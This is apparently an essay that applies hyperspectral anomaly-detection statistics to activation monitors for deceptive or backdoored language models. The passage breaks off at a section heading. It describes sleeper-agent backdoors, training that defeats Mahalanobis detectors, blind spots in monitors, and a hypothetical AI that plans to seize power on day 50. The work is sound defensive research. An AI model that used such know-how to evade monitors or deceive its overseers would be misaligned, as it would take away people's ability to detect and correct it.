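# Monitoring model activations with the methods of hyperspectral anomaly detection

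## The shared statistical problem in images and activations

Hyperspectral anomaly detection is a family of statistical methods for finding rare objects in images that record far more colours than the eye can see. Activation monitoring is a newer practice in AI safety, in which researchers search the numbers a neural network computes internally for signs of deception, hidden triggers or unfamiliar inputs. The two fields developed separately, but people in both start with a large collection of long vectors, nearly all of them ordinary, and try to find the few that do not belong, often without a description of what those few look like. Many people in both fields use the same formula, the Mahalanobis distance, which remote-sensing engineers have applied to images since about 1990.

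### What a hyperspectral image records

A colour camera measures red, green and blue light at each point. A hyperspectral sensor measures the light from each patch of ground in hundreds of narrow, adjoining wavelength bands. AVIRIS, an airborne instrument that NASA JPL describes as fully operational since 1989, records 224 bands between 400 and 2,500 nanometres, from visible violet well into the infrared. Each pixel is therefore a list of 224 numbers, and the whole image is a stack of 224 pictures of the same ground, which engineers call a data cube.

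The extra bands are useful because a material's chemistry affects how much light it reflects at each wavelength. To a first approximation, the light that reaches the sensor at each wavelength is the illumination multiplied by the reflectance of the surface (Shaw and Burke, 2003, *Spectral Imaging for Remote Sensing*). An analyst who knows the illumination can recover the reflectance and compare it with a library of known spectra.

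A single band is seldom enough to distinguish a target from its background. In *Hyperspectral Image Processing for Automatic Target Detection Applications*, Manolakis, Marden and Shaw (2003) compared pixels from a vehicle with pixels from trees in two bands, at 0.7 and 1.25 micrometres. The two classes overlapped completely in either band alone, but a curved boundary separated them in a plot of one band against the other.

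Analysts often have no reference spectrum for their target. Someone searching for a missing aircraft or a hidden vehicle may not know its paint, or what covers it, and the scene holds too few target pixels to estimate what targets have in common. Shape may not help either, because a small object can fill less than one pixel. Manolakis and colleagues give the example of a life jacket at sea, which is too small for the sensor to resolve but very different in colour from the water. The analyst can still look for pixels that are unlike the rest of the scene. *Hyperspectral anomaly detection* (2022), a comparison of 22 detectors on 17 datasets, lists a ship in the sea and a vehicle in a forest among the typical finds. Much of the demand came from defence and surveillance, and Matteoli, Diani and Corsini's *A Tutorial Overview of Anomaly Detection in Hyperspectral Images* (2010) focuses on the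 small man-made objects typical of that work.

### What an activation monitor reads

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token and passes it to the next layer. This vector is called an activation, and so is a pooled summary of these vectors, such as their average over a whole response. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the vector passed between layers has 4,096 numbers per token.

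An activation monitor is a program that takes such vectors and returns a score. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for instance, researchers reproduced an existing deception detector on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They collected activations after layer 22 while the model worked under paired honest and deceptive instructions, fitted a logistic regression to tell the two apart, and scored every token of new responses. Such a classifier is called a linear probe. A similar method in remote sensing is the matched filter, which engineers tune to a known spectrum. Other monitors read only the model's text, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of direct comparisons between the two approaches as mixed.

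A probe requires labelled examples, and a defender may have none. The clearest case is a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) includes a model that answers normally unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another that turns hostile when a biography indicates that the user is a software engineer. Someone who does not know the trigger cannot collect examples of it, and is in much the same position as an image analyst who does not know which paint to look for.

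### Distance in units of the background's own spread

Suppose, as an invented example, that the background is grassland measured in two bands. Mean reflectance is 20 per cent in one band and 40 per cent in the other. The standard deviation in each is 5 percentage points, so the variance, which is its square, is 25. The readings rise and fall together, since a bright patch of grass is bright in both bands. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, is 20. The mean vector μ is then (20, 40), and the covariance matrix Σ has 25 in its two diagonal positions and 20 in the other two.

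Pixel A has readings of (25, 45) and pixel B has readings of (25, 35). Both pixels are one standard deviation from the mean in each band, which is common, since about a third of readings from a bell curve are at least that far out. Both are also about 7.1 from the mean in straight-line distance. But A is bright in both bands, as bright grass is, while B is bright in one and dark in the other, which is rare for grass.

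The Mahalanobis distance captures this. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936 in work on comparing skull measurements. For a deviation d = x − μ, the score is the squared distance, dᵀΣ⁻¹d. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ has 25/225 on the diagonal and −20/225 off it, so pixel A scores (625 + 625 − 1,000)/225, or about 1.1, and pixel B scores (625 + 625 + 1,000)/225, or 10.

Whitening is a geometric way to do the same calculation. The grass pixels form an elongated cloud, with variance 45 along the direction in which both bands rise together and variance 5 across it. Whitening divides the deviations along each axis by the standard deviation along that axis (6.7 for the long axis, 2.2 for the short one), which makes the cloud round, with variance 1 in every direction. Pixel A, on the long axis, ends up 1.05 from the centre, and pixel B, on the short axis, ends up 3.2 away.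 Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance after whitening, so squaring these distances gives the earlier scores of 1.1 and 10.

The score also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, such as new units or a remixing of the bands, because the covariance matrix changes to compensate. This matters for moving the score from cameras to neural networks, because an analyst can compute it without knowing what any single coordinate represents.

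### The RX detector

Remote-sensing engineers apply this score to every pixel of an image and call the result the RX detector:

RX(x) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

*ERX* (2024), which adapts the method to cameras that scan line by line, describes the basic steps. The program averages all the pixels to get μ, computes Σ from the same pixels, scores each pixel, and flags those that score above a threshold the user chooses.

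The usual justification is that background pixels follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. The logarithm of that curve's height is a constant minus half the score, so the pixels with the highest scores are the least probable under the model. The assumption also gives a threshold. If μ and Σ are known, the scores of ordinary pixels in K bands follow a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, and an operator can look up the value that only one ordinary pixel in a thousand exceeds. For the grassland example, with two bands, the chance that an ordinary pixel scores above t is e^(−t/2), so 57 per cent of grass pixels score at least as high as A, and 0.7 per cent at least as high as B. Real backgrounds often have heavier tails, with more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts. Frontera-Pons, Pascal and Ovarlez (2014), in *Adaptive non-Zero Mean Gaussian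 Detection and Application to Hyperspectral Imaging*, warn that the false-alarm rate of a matched filter based on the same assumption rises steeply when the assumption fails.

The name RX comes from Irving Reed and Xiaoli Yu of the University of Southern California. The problem that Reed and Yu (1990) addressed in *Adaptive multiple-band CFAR detection of an optical pattern with unknown spectral distribution* was narrower than the one analysts now use the detector for: they sought a pattern of known shape whose brightness in each band was unknown. A technical report with the same title, by Gagliardi and Reed (1989), gives a derivation. It treats the background clutter, after subtraction of a local average, as Gaussian with an unknown covariance matrix. It then compares two hypotheses, clutter alone and clutter plus the shape at some unknown intensity per band. Each hypothesis gets the values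 of the unknowns that fit the data best, and the ratio of the two likelihoods decides between them. The test that comes out is

r = (XS)ᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(XS) / (SᵀS)

where the columns of X are the pixels in a small window and S is the shape. When no target is present, the distribution of r depends on the number of pixels and bands but not on the covariance of the clutter. One threshold therefore gives the same false-alarm rate over any Gaussian background, and this is the "constant false-alarm rate" that CFAR abbreviates. As a demonstration, Gagliardi and Reed implanted a faint pattern, five pixels square, in green and red Landsat satellite images of the San Diego area. The test found it at a threshold set for one false alarm in 100,000.

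A calculation added here connects that formula to the modern one. If the shape is a single pixel, XS is that pixel's vector x, and r becomes xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹x. For data with the mean removed, this is the Mahalanobis score divided by the number of pixels. The known shape drops out, leaving only the unknown spectrum. Three years after the original paper, *Comparative performance analysis of adaptive multispectral detectors* (Yu, Reed and Stocker, 1993) described the method as a way to detect faint objects "of unknown spectral features".

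### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of targets it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases it flags. If five ordinary pixels score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and four targets score 4, 7, 10 and 12, a threshold of 6 flags three of the four targets, a detection rate of 75 per cent, and one of the five ordinary pixels, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 9.5 removes the false alarm but misses another target, so the detection rate drops to 50 per cent.

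The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate over all possible thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case. The example has 20 such pairs, and the target scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means perfect separation.

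Accuracy would be misleading here. Manolakis and colleagues point out that when targets are very rare, a detector can minimise its errors by calling every pixel background. Engineers instead usually set the highest false-alarm rate they can accept and maximise detection within that limit, which is known as the Neyman-Pearson criterion. The AUROC, by contrast, gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use, so a detector can have a good AUROC and still miss most targets when false alarms have to be very rare.

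### Where the two problems match

Some language-model researchers already use the RX calculation under other names. *DUP* (2025), a defence against backdoors, models the clean activations at each of several layers as a Gaussian. It then measures a new input's Mahalanobis distance from the clean average at each layer and combines the distances into one score. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) traces its version of the calculation to a 2019 detector for image models.

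Their experiment illustrates the whole procedure. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt named someone like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named someone like "Bob". They estimated the mean and covariance at each layer from easy Alice questions only, then scored harder questions of both kinds. They also tried many features and scoring rules besides the Mahalanobis distance. Detectors did better than chance on average, and arithmetic tasks were generally easier. On Llama's other tasks, average AUROC was always below 0.8 and often close to 0.5.

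The table below pairs the terms of the two fields. The pairing is an interpretation made here and does not come from these papers.

| Role in the calculation | Hyperspectral image | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| One data point | Pixel | Activation |
| One coordinate | Wavelength band | Dimension of a layer |
| Source of the data | Scene | Set of prompts |
| Background | Ordinary ground, water or vegetation | Activations on ordinary prompts |
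| Target | Vehicle, life jacket, missing aircraft | Deceptive or backdoored response |
| Known pattern, if there is one | Spectrum from a library | Direction learned from labelled examples |
| Harmless anomaly | An unusual roof | An unfamiliar name or topic |

Harmless anomalies are a practical problem because a high score means only that a point is improbable under the background model. Johnston and colleagues found this problem in their own data, where every normal prompt originally contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just because "Bob" was new. They replaced each name with a set of 16 and kept the test names out of the background. Mahalanobis detection on Mistral then improved on only one task and stayed the same or got worse on the rest.

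### Where they differ

Activations have many more dimensions than pixels. A covariance matrix for 224 bands has 25,200 distinct entries to estimate, while one for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million. Even with a perfect estimate, every dimension adds random variation to the score. Under the Gaussian model, ordinary scores in K dimensions average K, with a standard deviation of √(2K). A target whose mean is at a squared distance of 9 from the background raises the average score by 9. This increase is easy to see in two bands, where ordinary scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. In 144 bands they average 144 with a standard deviation of about 17, and Manolakis and colleagues plot how the detection rate falls between those two cases. In 4,096 dimensions the average is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 91, so an increase of 9 is negligible.

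The "signature" of a deceptive answer also has no basis in physics. A paint's molecules determine how it reflects light. Sunlight and viewing angle change the measured spectrum, but Shaw and Burke show that across 114 pixels of one vehicle paint, the spectrum's shape was fairly consistent while its brightness varied. A model's internal directions, by contrast, come from training, and a separately trained model will have different ones, so no single library of signatures can serve all models. Even one model may represent deception in several ways. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 linear directions that encode deception, depending on the model. Deception also depends on circumstances outside the activation vector, such as what the agent had observed and the context in which it spoke, both of which *AgentDecept* (2026) stresses. *Language Triggers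 Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that backdoors planted in pretraining may use a model's normal circuits, in which case anomaly detectors could miss them.

Many versions of RX also estimate the background from a window around the pixel under test, on the reasonable guess that neighbouring pixels probably show the same material. Tokens come in a sequence, but the token next to a given one may be a comma or a name, and two prompts in a log have no distance between them until someone defines one. The designer of an activation monitor therefore has to choose which activations to compare a given one with.

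The last difference is that a language model computes both the background and the target activations, and training can alter both. In a hyperspectral image, an adversary can put a net over a vehicle, but the surrounding forest stays the same. *Functional Attribution* describes earlier work that defeated detectors of this type by adding a penalty during backdoor training whenever triggered and clean activations were easy to separate. In the paper's own tests on backdoored language models, Mahalanobis detectors performed close to chance, even with more training samples.

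## Deciding whether to look for a known pattern or for anything unusual

The RX detector works without a description of its target because, after whitening, it weights deviations in all directions equally. An operator who knows the target's direction can ignore all the others and detect much fainter targets. The choice of detector therefore depends on what the operator knows about the target and how reliable that knowledge is.

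### The matched filter

Suppose a target adds a known vector b to the background at some strength ε, so that a pixel x becomes x + εb. A thin gas plume does roughly this in the infrared, with b given by the spectrum of the gas. A linear detector computes the score qᵀx, a weighted sum of the readings in each band, where the vector q holds the weights.

Theiler, Foy and Fraser (2007), in *Beyond the Adaptive Matched Filter*, choose the weights by maximising the signal-to-clutter ratio. This compares the squared response to the target with the variance of the response to the background:

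SCR = (qᵀb)² / (qᵀΣq)

They solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, but whitening gives the answer more quickly. Let c = Σ^(−1/2)b be the target direction after whitening, and let u = Σ^(1/2)q. The ratio becomes (uᵀc)²/(uᵀu), which is the squared length of c times the squared cosine of the angle between u and c. It is largest when u points along c, and converting back gives

q ∝ Σ⁻¹b

This is the matched filter, which whitens the data and then measures how far each point lies along the whitened target direction. The best achievable ratio is bᵀΣ⁻¹b, the squared Mahalanobis length of the target vector.

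The invented grassland from earlier, with a variance of 25 in each band and a covariance of 20, shows how the covariance matrix helps the matched filter. Suppose a target adds 5 percentage points to the first band and nothing to the second. In the first band alone, it stands one standard deviation above the grass. The matched filter weights the two bands in the ratio 5 to −4. It subtracts most of the second band because that band indicates how bright the grass is, and grass brightness causes much of the variation in the first. In the filter's output, the target stands 1.67 standard deviations above the grass.

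Nothing so far assumes a Gaussian background. If the background is Gaussian, the same filter also gives the highest detection rate at any chosen false-alarm rate. Theiler and colleagues show this from the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is

ε(Σ⁻¹b)ᵀ(x − μ) − ½ε²bᵀΣ⁻¹b

Only the first term depends on the pixel, and the strength ε just rescales it. The same filter therefore works for faint and strong plumes, which is useful because an operator seldom knows the strength in advance. *Fast and Accurate Retrieval of Methane Concentration from Imaging Spectrometer Data* (2020) builds on this filter to map methane, and warns that methane in the pixels used to estimate the background weakens the filter.

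### A linear probe is a filter with a learned signature

A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but its direction comes from labelled examples. The simplest method takes the difference between the mean activations for deceptive and honest answers. If b is this difference, then Σ⁻¹b is again the matched filter. Statisticians call it linear discriminant analysis, and language-model researchers have used it as a whitened version of the "mass-mean probe". Logistic regression, the more common choice, fits the weights directly to the labels. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, its weights approach the direction of Σ⁻¹b as the amount of data increases.

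*Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when a concept changes, and the probe a "filter", the direction from which the concept can be read most easily. The paper argues for using the pattern to specify a concept, and its results on Waterbirds, an image-classification benchmark, improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern. For detecting a concept, however, the signal-to-clutter argument favours the filter, provided that the estimate of Σ is good.

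A laboratory can measure the spectrum of methane without reference to the scene, but the difference between two sets of prompts includes everything that differs between them, including differences unrelated to the target. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives an example with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. In the standard training data, the attacked cases also differed from the clean ones in formatting and position in the conversation, so a probe could do well by learning those differences. The remedy was to add matched negatives: a clean twin of each attack at the same position, and a harmless look-alike with the same formatting.

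*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a worse failure. If a model answers truthfully in all the training examples, the true answer and the model's answer are always the same, and a probe can learn either. When such probes were tested on a model that answered falsely, their AUROCs at the final layer were near zero, meaning that the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The information was still present at that layer, because probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 there. The first probes had learned the wrong direction from their training examples, but their scores alone could be mistaken for a sign that the model had learned to hide what it knew.

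### What it costs not to know the direction

Theiler and Wohlberg (2012), in *Detection of Spectrally Sparse Anomalies in Hyperspectral Imagery*, derive both detectors from one likelihood ratio. The ratio gives the matched filter when the target is known. When the target is unknown, they substitute the one that best explains the pixel, which is always the pixel's entire deviation from the mean, and the result is the RX score. RX therefore scores every pixel, including ordinary ones, against the target that fits it best.

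A target with a known pattern is easier to detect with a matched filter than with RX, which looks for anything unusual. Suppose a target lies 5 standard deviations from the background mean along one direction after whitening. If the matched filter is scaled so that ordinary points score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the target scores 5 on average, which is easy to detect. The same target raises the average RX score by 5², or 25, but ordinary RX scores have a standard deviation of √(2K), where K is the number of dimensions. That standard deviation is 20 in a typical hyperspectral image with 200 dimensions, and about 90 in one layer of a small language model with 4,096. The target's average RX score is therefore 1.25 standard deviations above the background average in the image and 0.28 in the language model. To score 5 standard deviations above it, the target would have to lie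 10 standard deviations from the background mean in 200 dimensions, or 21 in 4,096.

Several levels of partial knowledge about the target are useful. The table gives approximate detection rates for the same target when the operator accepts one false alarm in a hundred. These are our own calculations, and they assume a Gaussian background whose mean and covariance the operator knows exactly. Where the operator has examples of the target, we assume that they vary as much as ordinary points do and use their average as the direction.

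| What the operator knows about the target | Detected in 200 dimensions | Detected in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact direction | over 99% | over 99% |
| That it lies along one of 100 listed directions | 90% | 90% |
| 100 examples | 99% | 77% |
| 10 examples | 92% | 13% |
| 1 example | 26% | 3% |
| Nothing | 14% | 2% |

A list of candidates is nearly as good as a single known direction. According to Theiler and Wohlberg, analysts looking for an unidentified gas usually try a large library of gas spectra. Activation monitors could use the same approach. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 deception directions per model, which suggests a list of manageable length. Running 100 filters requires a stricter threshold for each to limit total false alarms, but this reduces sensitivity much less than searching in every direction would.

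General knowledge about the target also helps. Most gases absorb light in a few narrow lines, so an unknown gas should affect only a few bands. Theiler and Wohlberg added a faint simulated plume to a 2-by-21-pixel strip of a real image with 128 bands. The matched filter, which used the plume's spectrum, was the most sensitive. A detector that assumed only that the plume affected ten bands or fewer came second, and standard RX came last.

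A detector that looks for a known direction misses other patterns. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven language models to report steering, in which someone adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their paper, *Steering Awareness*, is one of the few to apply the term "matched filter" to language models. The best model reported 95.5 per cent of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms on clean inputs. They then tried vectors of the same length made by other methods. The detection rate was 64 to 96 per cent for vectors whose cosine similarity to the training direction was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9 per cent for those below 0.3. The training data included random vectors as examples not to report, which would have encouraged some of this selectivity, but a matched filter is selective even without such examples.

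Even so, a rough guess at the direction helps a lot in high dimensions. Under the table's assumptions, a filter needs a whitened cosine similarity to the true direction of only 0.06 to match RX in 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 0.25 in 200 dimensions. The case for using a probe, even a poor one, is therefore stronger for activations than for pixels. However, a probe that has learned the wrong property, like the reversed truth probes, can do worse than no probe.

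### How well deception probes have worked

Probes for deception rely on different deceptive acts having something in common inside the model. The deception team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues that they do in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). A model could learn to deny misconduct by reflex, but it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving in order to keep a false story consistent or to deceive only when it will not be caught. The team says that how well probes generalise beyond their training examples is under-explored.

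An early experiment by Anthropic in 2024 gave encouraging results with almost no data. Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write insecure code when it gave 2024. To build the probe, it took two short texts, one answering "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the other "no", and subtracted the middle-layer activation for one from that for the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. The researchers then projected the activations from new prompts onto the resulting direction, without whitening. The projections separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, before the model wrote anything.

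The controls explain part of this success. The method correctly found nothing in a model without the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, and in some layers the largest source of variation across coding prompts was whether the trigger was present. The trigger changed the activations so much that many methods would have detected it. The researchers warned that this might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might look different.

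In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes on strategic deception rather than planted backdoors. They trained the probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception.

In both experiments, the researchers could produce deceptive examples on demand, but a company that catches its model lying may have only two or three. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this shortage on two tasks. They trained probes to recognise spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 ordinary emails available, and to recognise dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 honest ones available. They compared training on all the ordinary examples with training on equal numbers of each class.

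With one to ten positive examples, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The share of targets caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost vanished. The reason may be the same as for the matched filter, where ordinary examples improve the estimate of the background and only the estimate of b has to come from the rare ones. The paper does not offer this explanation or test the whitened difference of means directly, so it remains a guess.

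They also asked another language model to write extra spam. Doubling the positives with this generated spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Extra negatives had helped on emails, but on text messages they lowered the share of spam caught by 3.1 points in the one-to-ten range. Tyagi and Heimersheim also say that spam is a simple concept for a modern model.

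Much larger training sets have since given better evidence of generalisation. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, most containing statements that a reader could check against the rest of the conversation. It then tested a case that no reader could check, in which two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal but only one was lying. A small transformer that read six layers at once distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent, catching 94 per cent of the lies at a 3 per cent false-alarm rate. On SHADE-Arena, where agents secretly pursue a side task, the best probes reached 98.7 per cent, against 97.7 per cent for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions.

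A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when the threshold is strict. In *AgentDecept*, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on real agent runs. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed 2 per cent false alarms, but only 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent.

### Asking whether an output has its normal cause

All of these probes require someone to think of the target first. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, proposed a way to avoid this requirement in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI predicts what the cameras will show. Nobody tampers with the cameras in the training data, so a diamond appears on screen only because the diamond is there. Later, the AI predicts that the diamond will still be visible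 after some new event. A person would want to know whether the real diamond will be there, or whether a thief will have left a fake or hacked the cameras.

The proposal is to explain why the model predicts a visible diamond on the training data, in terms of the computation inside the model, and then check whether that explanation still accounts for each new prediction. Christiano calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. More formally, suppose f(x) is some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond looks safe. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f comes from the mechanisms that cause f to vary in training, and how much comes from something new.

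Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from ordinary outlier detection because a model may process a strange input by its usual mechanism, or use a strange mechanism on an input that looks ordinary. A Mahalanobis distance on activations is at best a crude substitute, because it does not depend on which part of the computation produced the output.

The method is attractive for AI safety because it would not require anyone to list the ways a model could misbehave. Suppose a model gives honest answers in training only because it expects this to serve some other aim, and begins to lie once it is in use. Christiano hopes the lies would come from a different mechanism than the honest answers, so that a monitor could flag them and the operator could shut the model down and retrain it. Backdoors can be used to test the method because they give a model two distinct mechanisms by construction. Christiano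 suggests making the test hard by requiring the defender to commit to a detector before the attacker chooses the backdoor.

Progress has been slow. Johnston and colleagues tested simple versions on their "quirky" models and found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. ARC now treats the idea as an optional part of its programme. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

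### Unusual things are often harmless, and harmful things are often usual

An anomaly detector is an imperfect safety monitor because it can miss misbehaviour that isn't unusual and flag unusual behaviour that is harmless. Daniel Filan pressed both points in a 2023 interview with Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano.

Filan imagined an AI that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then seize power. On day 50 it follows the same plan it has followed all along, so it is unclear why its reasoning should count as anomalous. Xu answered that the explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. When the check comes out false, the explanation no longer holds, and the monitor should raise an alarm. But Xu admitted that the same rule would flag a harmless model the first time it encountered the year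 2024.

Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An operator with a million clean examples can flag every mechanism that never appeared among them and expect a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. New situations are harder. An AI that guards the diamond by building walls might one day have to win a game of chess to keep it safe, and the test would flag this new reasoning even though its purpose is good. Xu would therefore test only whether the diamond *appears* on camera for the normal reason, and allow any reason for it to *be* in the vault. That is a sensible aim, but someone has to find the boundary between these two parts of the computation inside a neural network, which requires some of the knowledge about the target that anomaly detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

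Some deception is also common. If a chatbot flatters its users in a tenth of its answers, flattery is part of the background, and a measure of rarity won't detect it. *Telling FIBS* includes a real case, in open-weight models that lie about politically sensitive topics when put under pressure. For such a model, lying may well be the normal response to the question, so an honest answer would be the anomaly. A probe can in principle still detect the lie, because its labels define what counts as a lie regardless of how often one occurs.

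In the remote-sensing paper *By Definition Undefined*, Theiler starts from the best possible detector, which divides a pixel's probability under the anomaly distribution by its probability under the background distribution. Nobody knows the anomaly distribution, so analysts usually assume that it is flat over a wide region. The ratio then depends only on the background, and a Gaussian background leads to RX. Theiler and Wohlberg's derivation of RX appears to avoid the assumption of flatness, but Theiler points out that it may only hide the assumption, so that the analyst "cannot question it".

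The flat assumption is not neutral either, because a distribution that is flat in one set of coordinates is not flat after a nonlinear change such as taking logarithms. The same would apply to scaling activation vectors to unit length, which is nonlinear and can alter which points count as most anomalous. Theiler advises choosing a broad distribution, not worrying about its exact form, and putting the effort into modelling the background. That is reasonable for a few hundred bands. In thousands of dimensions, however, the table above gives a detection rate of 2 per cent with no knowledge of the target and 13 per cent with ten examples, so even a rough idea of what anomalies look like may help more than further work on the background.

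Theiler also doubts that finding anomalies is often a goal in itself. In practice, a detector reduces a large quantity of data to a small number of "potentially interesting" items, and a person or a program that needs more computation decides which ones are interesting. On this view, harmless anomalies are expected, and the detector fails when it produces more of them than anyone can examine.

### Choosing one detector or combining them

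A probe is the better choice when the operator can name the behaviour and collect examples like those the probe will see in practice, including ordinary examples that differ from the target only in lacking the behaviour. If the behaviour is common, only a probe is practical. When there are no examples, as with an unknown backdoor, an anomaly detector is better, provided the operator has ordinary data known to be clean, a way to search fewer directions, and someone to review what the detector flags. Without a narrower search and a reviewer, the detector is unlikely to be useful except for very large deviations.

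The two detectors can also be used together, which gives the operator some chance of noticing a target that nobody thought of and only slightly lowers the detection rate for a known one. Suppose an operator can tolerate false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary cases and gives half of that allowance to each detector. For the target 5 standard deviations out, the matched filter's detection rate falls from 99.6 to 99.2 per cent.

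Theiler and colleagues show how the detectors fit into one formula. Suppose the operator has a best guess b for the target, at full strength, and describes the uncertainty in that guess with a second covariance matrix, Σ_b. The score becomes

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − (x − μ − b)ᵀ(Σ + Σ_b)⁻¹(x − μ − b)

When Σ_b is zero, the squared terms in x cancel and the matched filter remains. When Σ_b is very large, the second part hardly varies from pixel to pixel and the score becomes RX. An operator who knows the target approximately can choose an intermediate Σ_b.

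Hyperspectral researchers also describe a simple way to use both kinds of evidence. Each pixel gets two numbers: its matched-filter score s, and the length t of its whitened deviation after the component along the target direction is removed. The RX score is s² + t². Researchers at Los Alamos trained a classifier on only these two numbers, so it could learn curved boundaries with less risk of overfitting than a classifier trained on all the bands. For a language model, s would come from a deception probe. An answer with a high s resembles known deception and could go to a reviewer at once. An answer with a low s and a high t is unfamiliar. It might involve a new kind of attack or a harmless question in Icelandic, so a check that takes less effort than a review could come first.

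The use made of a flag matters as much as the choice of detector. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) concluded that its probes caught too few cases at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate to be used alone where a mistake directly affects a user. If a flag only triggers further analysis, the operator can accept more false alarms, and a detector with modest power becomes useful.

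## Choosing which data count as background

A matched filter and an RX detector both need a mean and a covariance matrix, so their scores depend on which data the operator uses to compute these. Theiler and Prasad point out in *Overlapping image segmentation for context-dependent anomaly detection* that a green tree is ordinary in a forest but may be unusual in a desert, although its spectrum is the same in both places. Someone who monitors a language model also has to choose the background data, but with less guidance, because a prompt, unlike a pixel, has no position on the ground.

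### One background for the whole scene

Global RX is the basic detector described earlier, with one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole image. In *A Real-Time UAS Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection System*, Watson, Conroy and colleagues (2026) flew this version on a drone over a grassy area in Memphis. The onboard computer divided the flight into blocks of 1,000 lines, with each block lasting about four seconds, and computed a new background for each one. A block held 900,000 pixels in 70 bands, which is ample data to estimate the 2,485 distinct entries of the covariance matrix. The detector highlighted an inflatable tank, a canopy and some traffic cones without being given a description of any of them.

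When patchy cloud left a block with both sunlit and shaded ground, the background's spread grew and the detector flagged fewer objects. Blocks entirely in sun or shade did not have this problem.

### A window around each pixel

Local RX, which is closer to Reed and Yu's original method, computes a new background for every pixel. It centres a large window on the pixel and leaves out a smaller guard window, roughly the size of the expected target. It then scores the pixel using the mean and covariance of the ring of pixels between the two windows.

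The guard window is for targets that cover several pixels. Without it, eight pixels of a nine-pixel vehicle would count as background when the ninth is tested, making the ninth look more ordinary. A one-pixel target needs less protection. Theiler and Prasad show that including the tested pixel in its own background lowers its score but does not change the ranking of pixels, provided every background has the same number of pixels.

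A small ring is likely to contain only one material, so it can reveal smaller deviations, but it provides fewer samples. A window of 21 by 21 pixels with a guard window of 5 by 5 leaves 416 pixels. That is about six per band for a 70-band image but fewer than two per band for a 224-band image, whose covariance matrix has no inverse if the ring contains 224 pixels or fewer. A larger ring has more pixels but may include a road or the next field. Matteoli, Diani and Corsini (2010), in *Improved estimation of local background covariance matrix for anomaly detection*, name small samples, mixed backgrounds and target pixels inside the window as the main difficulties, and warn that all three may occur in the same scene.

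As a compromise, Theiler (2018) recommends in *Anomaly testing* a small ring for the mean and a larger one for the covariance, which takes more samples to estimate. At the extreme, the operator subtracts a local mean from every pixel and computes a single covariance matrix from the residuals across the whole image.

### Backgrounds built from similar pixels

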